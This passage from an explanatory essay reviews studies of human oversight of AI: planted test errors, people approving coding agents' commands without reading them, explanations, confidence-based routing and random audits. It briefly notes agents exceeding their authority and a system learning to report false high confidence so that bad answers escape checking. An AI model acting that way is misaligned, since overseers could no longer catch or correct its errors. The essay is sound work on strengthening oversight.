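Most of the images that screeners rated as unrealistic showed weapons among loose items in a tray. Screeners rated 65% of the tray images as unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images with the weapon in a bag. Putting more of the weapons in bags should reduce the problem, but Riz à Porta and colleagues would keep some in trays because screeners might otherwise stop looking there.

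People can also remember the images. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, each of the two types of X-ray machine used about 1,000 stored images, showing about 250 objects from four angles each. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Scores rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from greater skill and how much from familiarity with the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images once the average score approaches 90%.

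### Errors nobody thought to plant

Planted errors may test the wrong thing even if clerks can't recognise them as planted. If the firm plants only wrong amounts, a clerk can earn every bonus by comparing amounts, without ever checking which bank account a payment goes to. The clerk would get an excellent score but still let through a payment to a fraudster's account.

Rahman's general theorem allows for shortcuts that nobody can detect. In his model, if no pattern of behaviour by the workers could expose a shortcut, a supervisor who takes it still finds everything that proper monitoring would find, so the shortcut does no harm. This result depends on considering every way the workers might misbehave. A firm can plant only the errors it has thought of. Past mistakes are the most realistic errors to plant, but they may be a poor guide to a new version of an AI system, which may make mistakes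 that none of its predecessors made.

This weakness is a reason to combine planted errors with thorough review of a few ordinary cases chosen at random. The review can reveal kinds of errors the firm didn't know about, and the firm can then plant those too.

### When a planted error escapes

When the clerk misses a planted error, the firm has to remove it before it causes harm. If 1,000 cases include 50 planted errors, a clerk who finds 80% of errors misses ten of the planted ones. If the program is wrong in 0.2% of the other cases, the clerk also misses about 0.4 real errors. The missed planted errors outnumber the missed real ones by about 26 to one. If the firm failed to remove 4% of the missed planted errors, it would roughly double the damage.

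A planted error can also cause trouble when someone finds it. In April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's airport saw an image of what looked like a bomb. It was a test image, and Schneier (2006) explains in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* that the software normally shows the words "This is a test" after a brief delay, but this time it did not. The screeners searched the bags by hand and found nothing that matched the image. According to AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown*, officials closed the security checkpoints for two hours and arriving flights were at least 90 minutes late. The Los Angeles Times' *A ‘Suspicious Image’ Disrupts Atlanta Airport* reported that at least 120 flights were affected.

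The screener and her colleagues did what they should have done with a real bomb. The software that was supposed to end the test failed. A firm that plants errors in a live system therefore needs a separate record of them to consult when the normal signal fails.

### Fair scores and trust

Secret tests could make supervisors feel that their employer distrusts them, especially if the tests resemble traps. Rahman cites police departments that dropped wallets containing marked money near officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. A planted payment error tests attention rather than honesty, but that difference may not matter to a clerk who loses a job for missing one.

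In Yin and colleagues' scheme, workers know the share of planted errors and the size of the bonus, because the incentive wouldn't work otherwise. The employer only has to hide which cases are tests. Yin and colleagues also call for fair wages, transparent policies and respect for workers' autonomy. But their model leaves out resentment, so it can't predict whether people who dislike being tested would check less carefully or quit.

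Much may depend on how the employer uses the scores. A score based on a few planted errors is partly luck, because some errors are harder to find than others. Buser and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. For that share to reach 70%, enough for a first impression, each screener had to see 93 to 189 inserted images in half a year, depending on the period. For decisions that affect a person's job, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 80%. Reaching 80% took an average of 214 images, spread over about 7,400 bags.

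Some employers judge screeners on only one month of scores. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US government's audit office, describes the rules of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports. Local directors must review the scores every month and send anyone below a target to remedial training. Screeners at the European airport saw an average of 345 inserted images in half a year, or about 58 a month. At that rate, a screener who finds 80% of images in the long run would score below 75% in about one month out of six by chance alone.

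The TSA was also missing much of its test data. GAO found that some airports had not reported scores between 2009 and 2014, and officials said they did not systematically analyse test results for national trends. GAO attributed the missing scores to incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploads. It has since recorded that the TSA followed its recommendation to submit complete results.

An employer who wants people to accept the tests can pool scores over several months and respond to low scores with training before imposing penalties. A bonus for each planted error found depends less on luck than a pass mark does, because one unlucky miss costs the clerk $7.50, which the clerk can earn back by finding the next planted error.

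## What people do when they approve AI agents' actions

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps and chooses the steps itself. A programmer might ask one to fix a bug in an online shop. The agent reads files, changes code, runs commands and installs software until it reports that the job is done. Most evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming.

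Many agents pause before certain steps to ask the user for permission, a request called an approval prompt. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked by default before running a command or modifying a file, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes other tools that ask for a single decision on a whole plan, and some that ask only before the agent leaves a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little damage.

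### An approval is not a check

An approval looks the same in the log whether or not the user read the command. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) call a person who must approve every output a gate in the process. If that person approves outputs out of habit, this step provides no oversight.

Approval rates don't show whether users checked the requests they approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. If 97% of the requests are acceptable, someone who checks each one perfectly will also approve 97%. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they are clearly willing to refuse some of what it proposes.

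Even a user who reads the prompt may not learn much from it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show commands, not their effects on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The paper analyses 290 reports of problems and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. Because people report problems but not uneventful sessions, these counts can't show how risky it is to switch the prompts off.

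### Planting a dangerous command

Anthropic had a research vendor test whether people read what they approve. The 1,053 paid professional testers worked on code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured.

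Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not protecting their own files, so under the basic rule they had little reason to read carefully. Developers with more to lose might do better. But low stakes don't explain why rejections fell during the session, because the stakes stayed the same. Fatigue or habit might explain the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the dangerous command at random, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

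Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers approved. The testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make the classifier the default for several subscription plans in August 2026. It did not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same test. Without that figure, the 89% is hard to interpret, because a program that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

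In another experiment, by Yan (described in *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance. The rules blocked fewer of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority than either other method. People had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached.

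### Reading the code but not the commands

Developers who use agents can check both the code an agent writes and the actions it takes along the way. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about both. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

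People met the "at least one of seven" criterion if they often approved just one type of action without close review. For any single type, the share who did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Some of those approvals may have been sensible.

The gap may exist because developers expect to bear more of the loss from bad code. Faulty code stays in the project, where colleagues can find it and ask who accepted it. A command that exposes a password may leave no trace in the code, and only 20% of the respondents logged or audited their agents' actions. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

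The researchers asked developers whether they knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents. Among those who did, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The association remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This may be because people who approve freely run into more incidents.

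The answers are self-reports from people recruited through social media and an online research platform. After removing careless, duplicate and automated responses, the researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions. The survey can show that the same person may review code carefully and approve agents' actions carelessly, but not how common this is among developers in general.

### Where a check breaks down

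People can put real effort into checking and still miss the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, in which an agent wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible defect that made the automatic tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the tests didn't catch. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

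In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

The researchers traced what happened in the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results.

| How the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory tests alone | 6 |
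| Made only a general check, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In most of the 43 failures, the participant had done more than the compulsory tests. The largest group ran checks that were unlikely to find the defect, such as asking the agent whether its own code was right. In 34 of the 43, participants rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5.

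Participants who fixed the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't, though part of the extra time presumably went into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing, 62% compared with 43%. A firm that judged care by keyboard activity could therefore penalise its best reviewers.

Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert, but that a single success may undo the effect.

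The second group had only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The comparison remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the task, but it is fragile. Their other figures imply that participants fixed 14 defects after a visible failure, while these two counts add up to 13. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, that group's result becomes 2 of 11, and a simple exact test gives a p-value of about 0.14.

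The drop to 9% is also larger than fading alertness would explain. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure fixed it 39% of the time, so the rate should have returned to about that level if alertness had simply worn off. Either success made people less careful than they had been at the start, or the six people had bad luck. The researchers call the finding suggestive.

### Neglect or a better use of attention?

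As people gain experience with agents, they stop approving each step. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off the permission prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, with interruptions rising from 5% to about 9% of turns in an earlier Anthropic study reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users seem to move from approving everything to intervening when needed, but the increase may partly reflect how the tool works. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, while those who have switched off approval prompts have to interrupt it. Their agents may also do more in each turn, so 9% of turns could mean fewer interventions per action.

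The basic rule can help decide whether the change is sensible. Suppose a developer's time is worth $1 a minute, and reading a command properly takes 15 seconds, or $0.25. If one command in 1,000 would do $200 of damage and reading catches half of these, each check prevents only $0.10 of damage on average. Reading the agent's plan takes three minutes, or $3. If one plan in ten misunderstands the task and would waste an hour, and the developer spots 80% of these, reading each plan prevents $4.80 of waste on average. With these figures, the developer should read the plan and let the commands through.

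If the agent can reach the company's customer database, and one command in 10,000 would do $100,000 of damage, reading a command is worth $5, twenty times what it costs. People can't rely on intervening later instead, because a deletion may finish before anyone can interrupt it.

Some developers do seem to check agents more closely when more is at stake. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of programming agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. One user read every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to leave the agent alone when building a prototype for a demonstration.

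The interviewees spent most of their effort setting limits, planning with the agent and reviewing the result. They rarely watched the agent work. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this may be because the interviewees gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. But many also assumed that the agent had followed its plan. Sengupta and colleagues had to make the same assumption about their robot. A developer who checks only the plan won't see where the agent departed from it.

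The survey by Wu and colleagues gives more reason for concern. More than half of the respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), while 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky command. The survey found no link between granting agents more autonomy and using more safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access. Such a link might be expected if people who granted more autonomy were shifting their attention to other protections. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving most types of action without close review more often than others did.

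So it is often reasonable to stop approving an agent's actions one by one, but many people seem to stop regardless of what the agent can damage. The next step is to decide which actions still need a person's attention.

### Eight tutors and 159 students

Checking can also stop feeling worthwhile because nothing happens afterwards. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors for three months on a university course with 159 students. Besides teaching and grading, the tutors had to read at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and write feedback on how the assistant had behaved.

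The tutors found the workload manageable but the work repetitive, and several doubted that it had any effect. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They valued the work when they learned something useful for their own teaching, or when they expected their comments to improve the assistant for later students.

After two months, the researchers changed the software so that tutors could choose which conversations to read, share interesting ones with colleagues and send messages to students. The researchers also used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions. Tutors liked choosing and sharing conversations, and they better understood the purpose of the work. They still couldn't tell whether a particular comment made a difference.

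Their doubts were largely justified. The assistant changed only once during the course, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before using it. If nobody acts on a report, the check that produced it prevents nothing, however carefully the supervisor reads. An employer can fix this by acting on reports and telling supervisors what changed, but not by improving the screen layout.

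The study covered one course and eight people. It examined how the tutors experienced the work but did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they found, so bored tutors may still have reviewed well.

### Does overseeing agents wear down the ability to oversee?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from Bainbridge's point that operators lose the skills they need to take over. People who use agents do less of the work and thinking themselves, so they lose skill and awareness of what is going on and become worse at noticing when the agent goes wrong. Companies may then train new agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries and simple-looking plans, which make careful checking even harder.

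The argument holds only if oversight depends on skill, and there is some evidence that it does. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

The claim that overseeing destroys the skill is less certain. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on declining skills and critical thinking among people who use automation, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But letting a model write an essay is different from checking a model's work. Someone who works through an agent's code line by line may keep much of their skill or even improve it. *The Institutional Window*'s model, described earlier, depends heavily on how much people learn from checking correct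 work. People who delegate work and then approve it without reading it are most at risk of losing the skill.

Tiredness is a separate problem from lost skill, which would take practice to restore. Testers in Anthropic's study rejected fewer dangerous commands later in the session, but this may be a temporary lapse that a break would fix, as rest did for Mackworth's observers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, regular work without AI, and planted errors to show when someone's judgement is getting worse.

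Dissanayake and colleagues found no relationship between experience with agents and success at fixing silent defects. If using agents steadily weakened oversight, more experienced users should have missed more. Participants also improved during the session, from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. Neither result rules out a slow decline over years, especially since people who already program well may be the first to take up agents, and their skill could hide such a decline. A direct test would follow the same supervisors for many months, measure how many planted errors they find, and randomly assign some of them to do part of the work by hand.

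Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that users must authorise as it works. This difference is a good reason to expect adapting to agents to be harder, but people may still manage it. Mitchell and colleagues argue more convincingly that better explanations alone won't solve the problem, because a tired or unskilled supervisor may not use them.

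### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

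These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The duties also cover only some uses of AI. Faas and colleagues note that the oversight duty may apply to systems that help grade or assess students, but an ordinary programming agent is not high-risk merely because it can delete files.

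The Act addresses several of the conditions for a successful check, such as information, training and the power to intervene. It also requires that overseers be able to stay alert to automation bias. This is harder to achieve through design, because alertness also depends on overseers' other work and what they gain by finishing it.

Suppose the clerk's payment program came under these rules. The firm could appoint the clerk as overseer, explain the program's weaknesses and provide a working stop button. The threat of a fine might persuade the firm to pay for the time that checking takes or to drop a throughput target. If it does neither, the clerk still loses more than they gain by checking a payment. An inspector would find an approval beside every payment, whether or not the clerk had checked it.

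## Making checks cheaper and choosing which cases get one

A firm can give the clerk a reason to check payments without changing the clerk's pay. It can make each check quicker, which lowers k, or send the clerk only the payments that are most likely to be wrong or would do the most damage if wrong, which raises p × L.

At an error rate of 0.2%, a check prevents $0.08 of damage and costs $0.30. If the firm displays each payment beside its invoice and the clerk can compare them in six seconds, the cost k falls to $0.06 and the check is worth making. But a quicker check also has to find enough errors. If a short summary of the invoice cuts the clerk's time from 30 seconds to 15 but lowers the detection rate from 80% to 30%, the value of a check after costs falls from $0.50 to $0.15 at an error rate of 2%.

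### Following a path through a maze

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) varied how much effort it took to check an AI's answers in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time, roughly as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

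The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. In the table, a positive number means the change reduced overreliance.

| Change | Maze | Reduction in overreliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | easy (10 × 10) | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | medium (25 × 25) | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
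| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | hard (50 × 50) | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| $0.50 instead of $0.01 per correct maze | hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

These estimates are probably in log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in a hard maze were nearly six times as high without the path as with it.

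The AI's path saves people a lot of searching in a hard maze but little in an easy one, where they can find the exit themselves about as quickly as they can follow the path. Written directions ("left, up, right") contain the same information but take longer to follow, and people given them accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people given no explanation. In a small exploratory study, 15 participants saw a version in which the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion.

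In the study that varied both, the larger bonus reduced overreliance less than the highlighted path did (0.93 versus 2.47). The AI was wrong in about a quarter of these mazes, so a perfect check was worth at most a quarter of a cent with the small bonus and 12.5 cents with the large one. At the $12 an hour that participants usually earned in these studies, those amounts pay for less than a second of checking and about 38 seconds, respectively. Many people presumably checked for reasons other than the bonus.

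The last study measured how much the saving was worth to participants, who could give up part of their reward to have an explanation. On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for the highlighted path than for written directions, a difference of roughly two cents per maze.

The mazes were an unusually favourable test. Every wrong path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully would find the error. Real explanations of wrong answers can be fluent and consistent, with no visible error. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were ideal and the stakes low, and some participants enjoyed solving mazes.

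### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They compare the maze to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to confirm. For example, it can take a very long time to work out whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by going through the connections one by one.

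Most explanations in the reviewed experiments instead show which features influenced the AI most, such as the words that made it classify a review as positive, or the facts that made it predict that a defendant would reoffend. A supervisor can learn from this how the AI reached its prediction, but still can't tell whether the defendant will reoffend.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies and ask whether people and AI together did better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance. In five of the results, the AI's explanation allowed people to verify its answer, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have contributed nothing.

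The split is almost too clean, since Fok and Weld already knew how each study had turned out when they decided which explanations allowed verification. The maze results also suggest that allowing verification isn't enough, and that an explanation must make verifying the answer take less effort than working it out again. People could verify the highlighted path in both easy and hard mazes, but it made a clear difference only in the hard ones.

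### Quoted passages and written justifications

Later experiments have tested explanations written by language models. Such explanations are easy to add to almost any system. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues at Australia's national science agency asked people to check facts that an AI had extracted from articles about endangered animals. The researchers had planted plausible errors, so about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had only the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation of why the answer was right.

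Both the paragraphs and the explanations made checking faster. People with the paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as those with the full article, but people with the explanations caught fewer of the errors. In terms of the basic rule, both aids lowered k, but the explanations also lowered q. Some evidence suggests this drop in error detection was worse for complex answers, where a faster check would be most useful.

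The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. A model asked to look for faults might have done better, but a product that generates a reason for every answer it gives does much the same as the model in this experiment.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes research findings on how explanations affect people's reliance on AI as conflicting. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right. The paper proposes judging a justification by how well it helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, which is a better standard than how convincing they find it.

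Designers can also make it harder to accept an answer without reading it, for example by making people wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment such measures led people to accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones.

Money spent on making checks easier brings the largest return when many people check the same thing. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) makes this point about scientific papers, where an author structures an argument once but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. Similarly, the clerk's firm can improve its payment display once and benefit at every check. If the new display saves ten seconds per payment, it is worth $10,000 over 100,000 checks.

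### Sending people the uncertain cases

A firm can also have the clerk check only the suspicious payments. Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to each answer, which estimates the probability that the answer is right. Routing by confidence means accepting answers that score above some threshold and sending the rest to a person.

Suppose the program prepares 1,000 payments and makes 20 errors, 15 of them among the 100 payments with the lowest confidence scores. As before, a check costs $0.30 and finds 80% of errors, and each uncaught error costs $50.

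| Payments checked | Errors found | Cost of checks | Damage from remaining errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 100 at random | 1.6 | $30 | $920 | $950 |
| 100 least confident | 12 | $30 | $400 | $430 |
| All 1,000 | 16 | $300 | $200 | $500 |

Checking the other 900 payments would find four more errors for $270, or $67.50 per error. That is worth paying if an error does $50,000 of damage, but not if it does $50.

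Routing also brings the clerk's interests closer to the firm's. A clerk who bears 10% of the damage gains only $0.08 from checking an average payment, but $0.60 from checking one of the uncertain 100, where the error rate is 15%. A check costs $0.30, so the clerk has a reason to check the uncertain payments even without a bonus.

When payments differ in size, confidence alone is a poor guide to which ones to check. Checking a payment with a 0.1% chance of causing a $50,000 loss prevents $40 of losses on average, compared with $6 for checking one of the uncertain $50 payments. The firm should therefore rank payments by expected loss, p × L.

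Confidence scores can help people choose what to check, just as knowing in advance that a program is weak on foreign payments can, but the scores can also pick out individual cases. Holstein and colleagues also used them to decide where their dynamic bonus applied, though people in that study still saw every picture.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested routing on the realistic task of judging whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. Their AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

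The AI got 87.7% of the sentences right, and the majority vote of several people recruited online got 80.6% right. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold from those that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones.

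Showing people search results and quoted evidence for the uncertain sentences was the most effective form of help, and raised overall accuracy further, to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the AI too much, like the participants who read justifications in Irons and colleagues' study. As people gained practice, though, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed them towards an answer did harm.

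### How much people added to fact-checking

Agarwal and colleagues worked out where the threshold should be. In their experiment, people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The language model GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates to match how often such statements were true, giving a probability x for each one. An AI deciding alone picks the more likely answer, so it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.

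In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with x on the screen. The researchers used the results to estimate V(x), the probability that a person who sees x gives the correct answer. To maximise accuracy, people should decide whenever

**V(x) > max(x, 1 − x).**

At x = 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI did no better than chance. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than if they had followed the AI. The best design therefore automates judgments of those statements and leaves the ones in between, about 45% of the total, to people.

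V(x) also shows how much of the AI's information to give people. Its curve bends upwards, like a shallow U, so people do better on average when they see each exact probability than when they see one average for a mixed group of cases. The curve is nearly flat in the middle of the range, so the exact probability helps little there.

These predictions assume that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Agarwal and colleagues tested the predictions in a second stage with about 2,000 new participants.

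| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its exact probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its exact probability | 74.9% |

Results for all the tested designs were within about two percentage points of the predictions. Once the AI could decide on its own the cases it was confident about, people's judgement added 1.6 points, of which only 0.2 came from showing them the AI's exact probability.

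The 1.6 points took a lot of work. Under the best design, people spent an average of about 20 seconds per statement, counting the automated ones as zero. Each additional correct answer therefore took about 21 minutes, or $12.50 at the clerk's hourly rate. The design maximises accuracy and ignores this cost. A firm that takes it into account should give a statement to a person only when

**(V(x) − max(x, 1 − x)) × L > k.**

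If a human judgement takes 45 seconds and costs $0.45, even the most uncertain statement is worth sending to a person only if a wrong answer would do more than $3.75 of damage. This minimum damage rises towards the edges of the range, where people are barely better than the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using web search. It was right 86.4% of the time on its own. The best design would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but they would add only 0.4 percentage points to accuracy because most of those statements lie near the edge of the range. This estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer key. When the researchers reviewed 20 of the model's apparent mistakes, they attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous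 labels.

### A cheap test before an expensive one

A firm can choose which cases to check by using two-stage evaluation instead of the system's own confidence. Every case gets a quick test, and only those that fail it get a full check.

Suppose a separate program compares each payment with past invoices, at a cost of $0.01 per payment. It flags 75% of bad payments and 5% of good ones. Out of 1,000 payments, 20 of them bad, it flags 15 bad ones and 49 good ones. The clerk checks these 64 for $19.20 and finds 12 of the 15 bad ones. Including $10 for the program, the total cost is $29.20, about the same as routing by confidence in the earlier example.

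The detection rate of the whole process is the product of the detection rates of its two stages, here 0.75 × 0.8 = 60%. A more careful clerk can't raise it above 75%, because a bad payment that passes the first test never reaches them. To catch more than 75%, the firm has to make the first test more sensitive, which usually means more false alarms for the clerk.

For AI agents, a quick test might be to search the log of what the agent did for contradictions. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of these cases no agent acted on it. A program that found such passages could show them to a supervisor, who would not have to read the whole log.

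But the study covered only failed runs, and a language model annotated them. Successful runs may contain contradictions too. If a test flagged 72% of failing runs and 30% of successful ones, and 2% of runs failed, only about one in 21 flagged runs would be a failure. The supervisor would have to look at nearly a third of all runs.

### Errors the system is confident about

Routing cannot catch an error that comes with high confidence. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences. About 111 of those were among the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125, more than half, were sentences that nobody would check.

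A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers with a score of 90% are right. To correct a badly calibrated score, firms need a sample of cases with known answers. Agarwal and colleagues had a database of about 42,000 labelled statements to use. A correction can go out of date when the system or its cases change.

Good calibration isn't enough for routing. A program that is right 98% of the time and reports 98% confidence in every payment is perfectly calibrated, but the clerk can't use its scores to choose which payments to check. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a milder form of this problem. Even after calibration, the AI's confidence was too weakly related to its accuracy to identify the questions where people would do better. People also struggled with many of the questions the AI got wrong, so sending them those questions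 helped less than it might have.

People who receive the uncertain cases may also change. A clerk should notice errors more easily when they appear in 15% of payments than when they appear in 2%. But after months of handling only odd cases, the clerk may forget what an ordinary payment looks like, or become too suspicious of one. Agarwal and colleagues argue that people's expectations depend on which cases they receive, and when the researchers withheld the exact probabilities, they told participants what share of the statements they were given was true. The effect of seeing only difficult cases for months is harder to predict from an experiment that takes less than an hour.

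If the system responds to being watched, using its own confidence to decide which answers people check could also lead training to reward it for reporting high confidence in a bad answer, because a high score keeps the answer from being checked.

### Checking some cases at random

The firm has to check a random sample of cases with high confidence scores to find out how many errors get through in those cases. These checks also keep the clerk familiar with ordinary payments, and a high score no longer guarantees that a payment will go unchecked.

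In the earlier example, the 900 confident payments contain five errors. A random check of 50 of them costs $15 and will usually find nothing. A sample this small can't reliably distinguish an error rate of 0.5% from one of 1%, but it can reveal a large increase. If the error rate jumped to 5%, 50 checks would find at least one error 87% of the time.

Showing that a low rate really is low takes many more checks. If n random checks find no errors, the firm can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below

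**3 / (n × q).**

If checks catch 80% of errors, the firm needs 500 clean checks, costing $150 in total, to show that the program's error rate is below the clerk's break-even point of 0.75%. It can spread these checks over ten batches of payments, as long as the program doesn't change in the meantime.

The formula includes q because the clerk also misses some errors in the random sample. The firm can estimate q by planting errors and counting how many the clerk finds. If the clerk finds 80% of the planted errors, and finds two real errors in 500 random checks, the best estimate of the error rate is 2 / (500 × 0.8) = 0.5%. Because that estimate is based on only two errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06% to 1.8%, so the firm can't yet tell whether the high-confidence payments are safe to leave unchecked.
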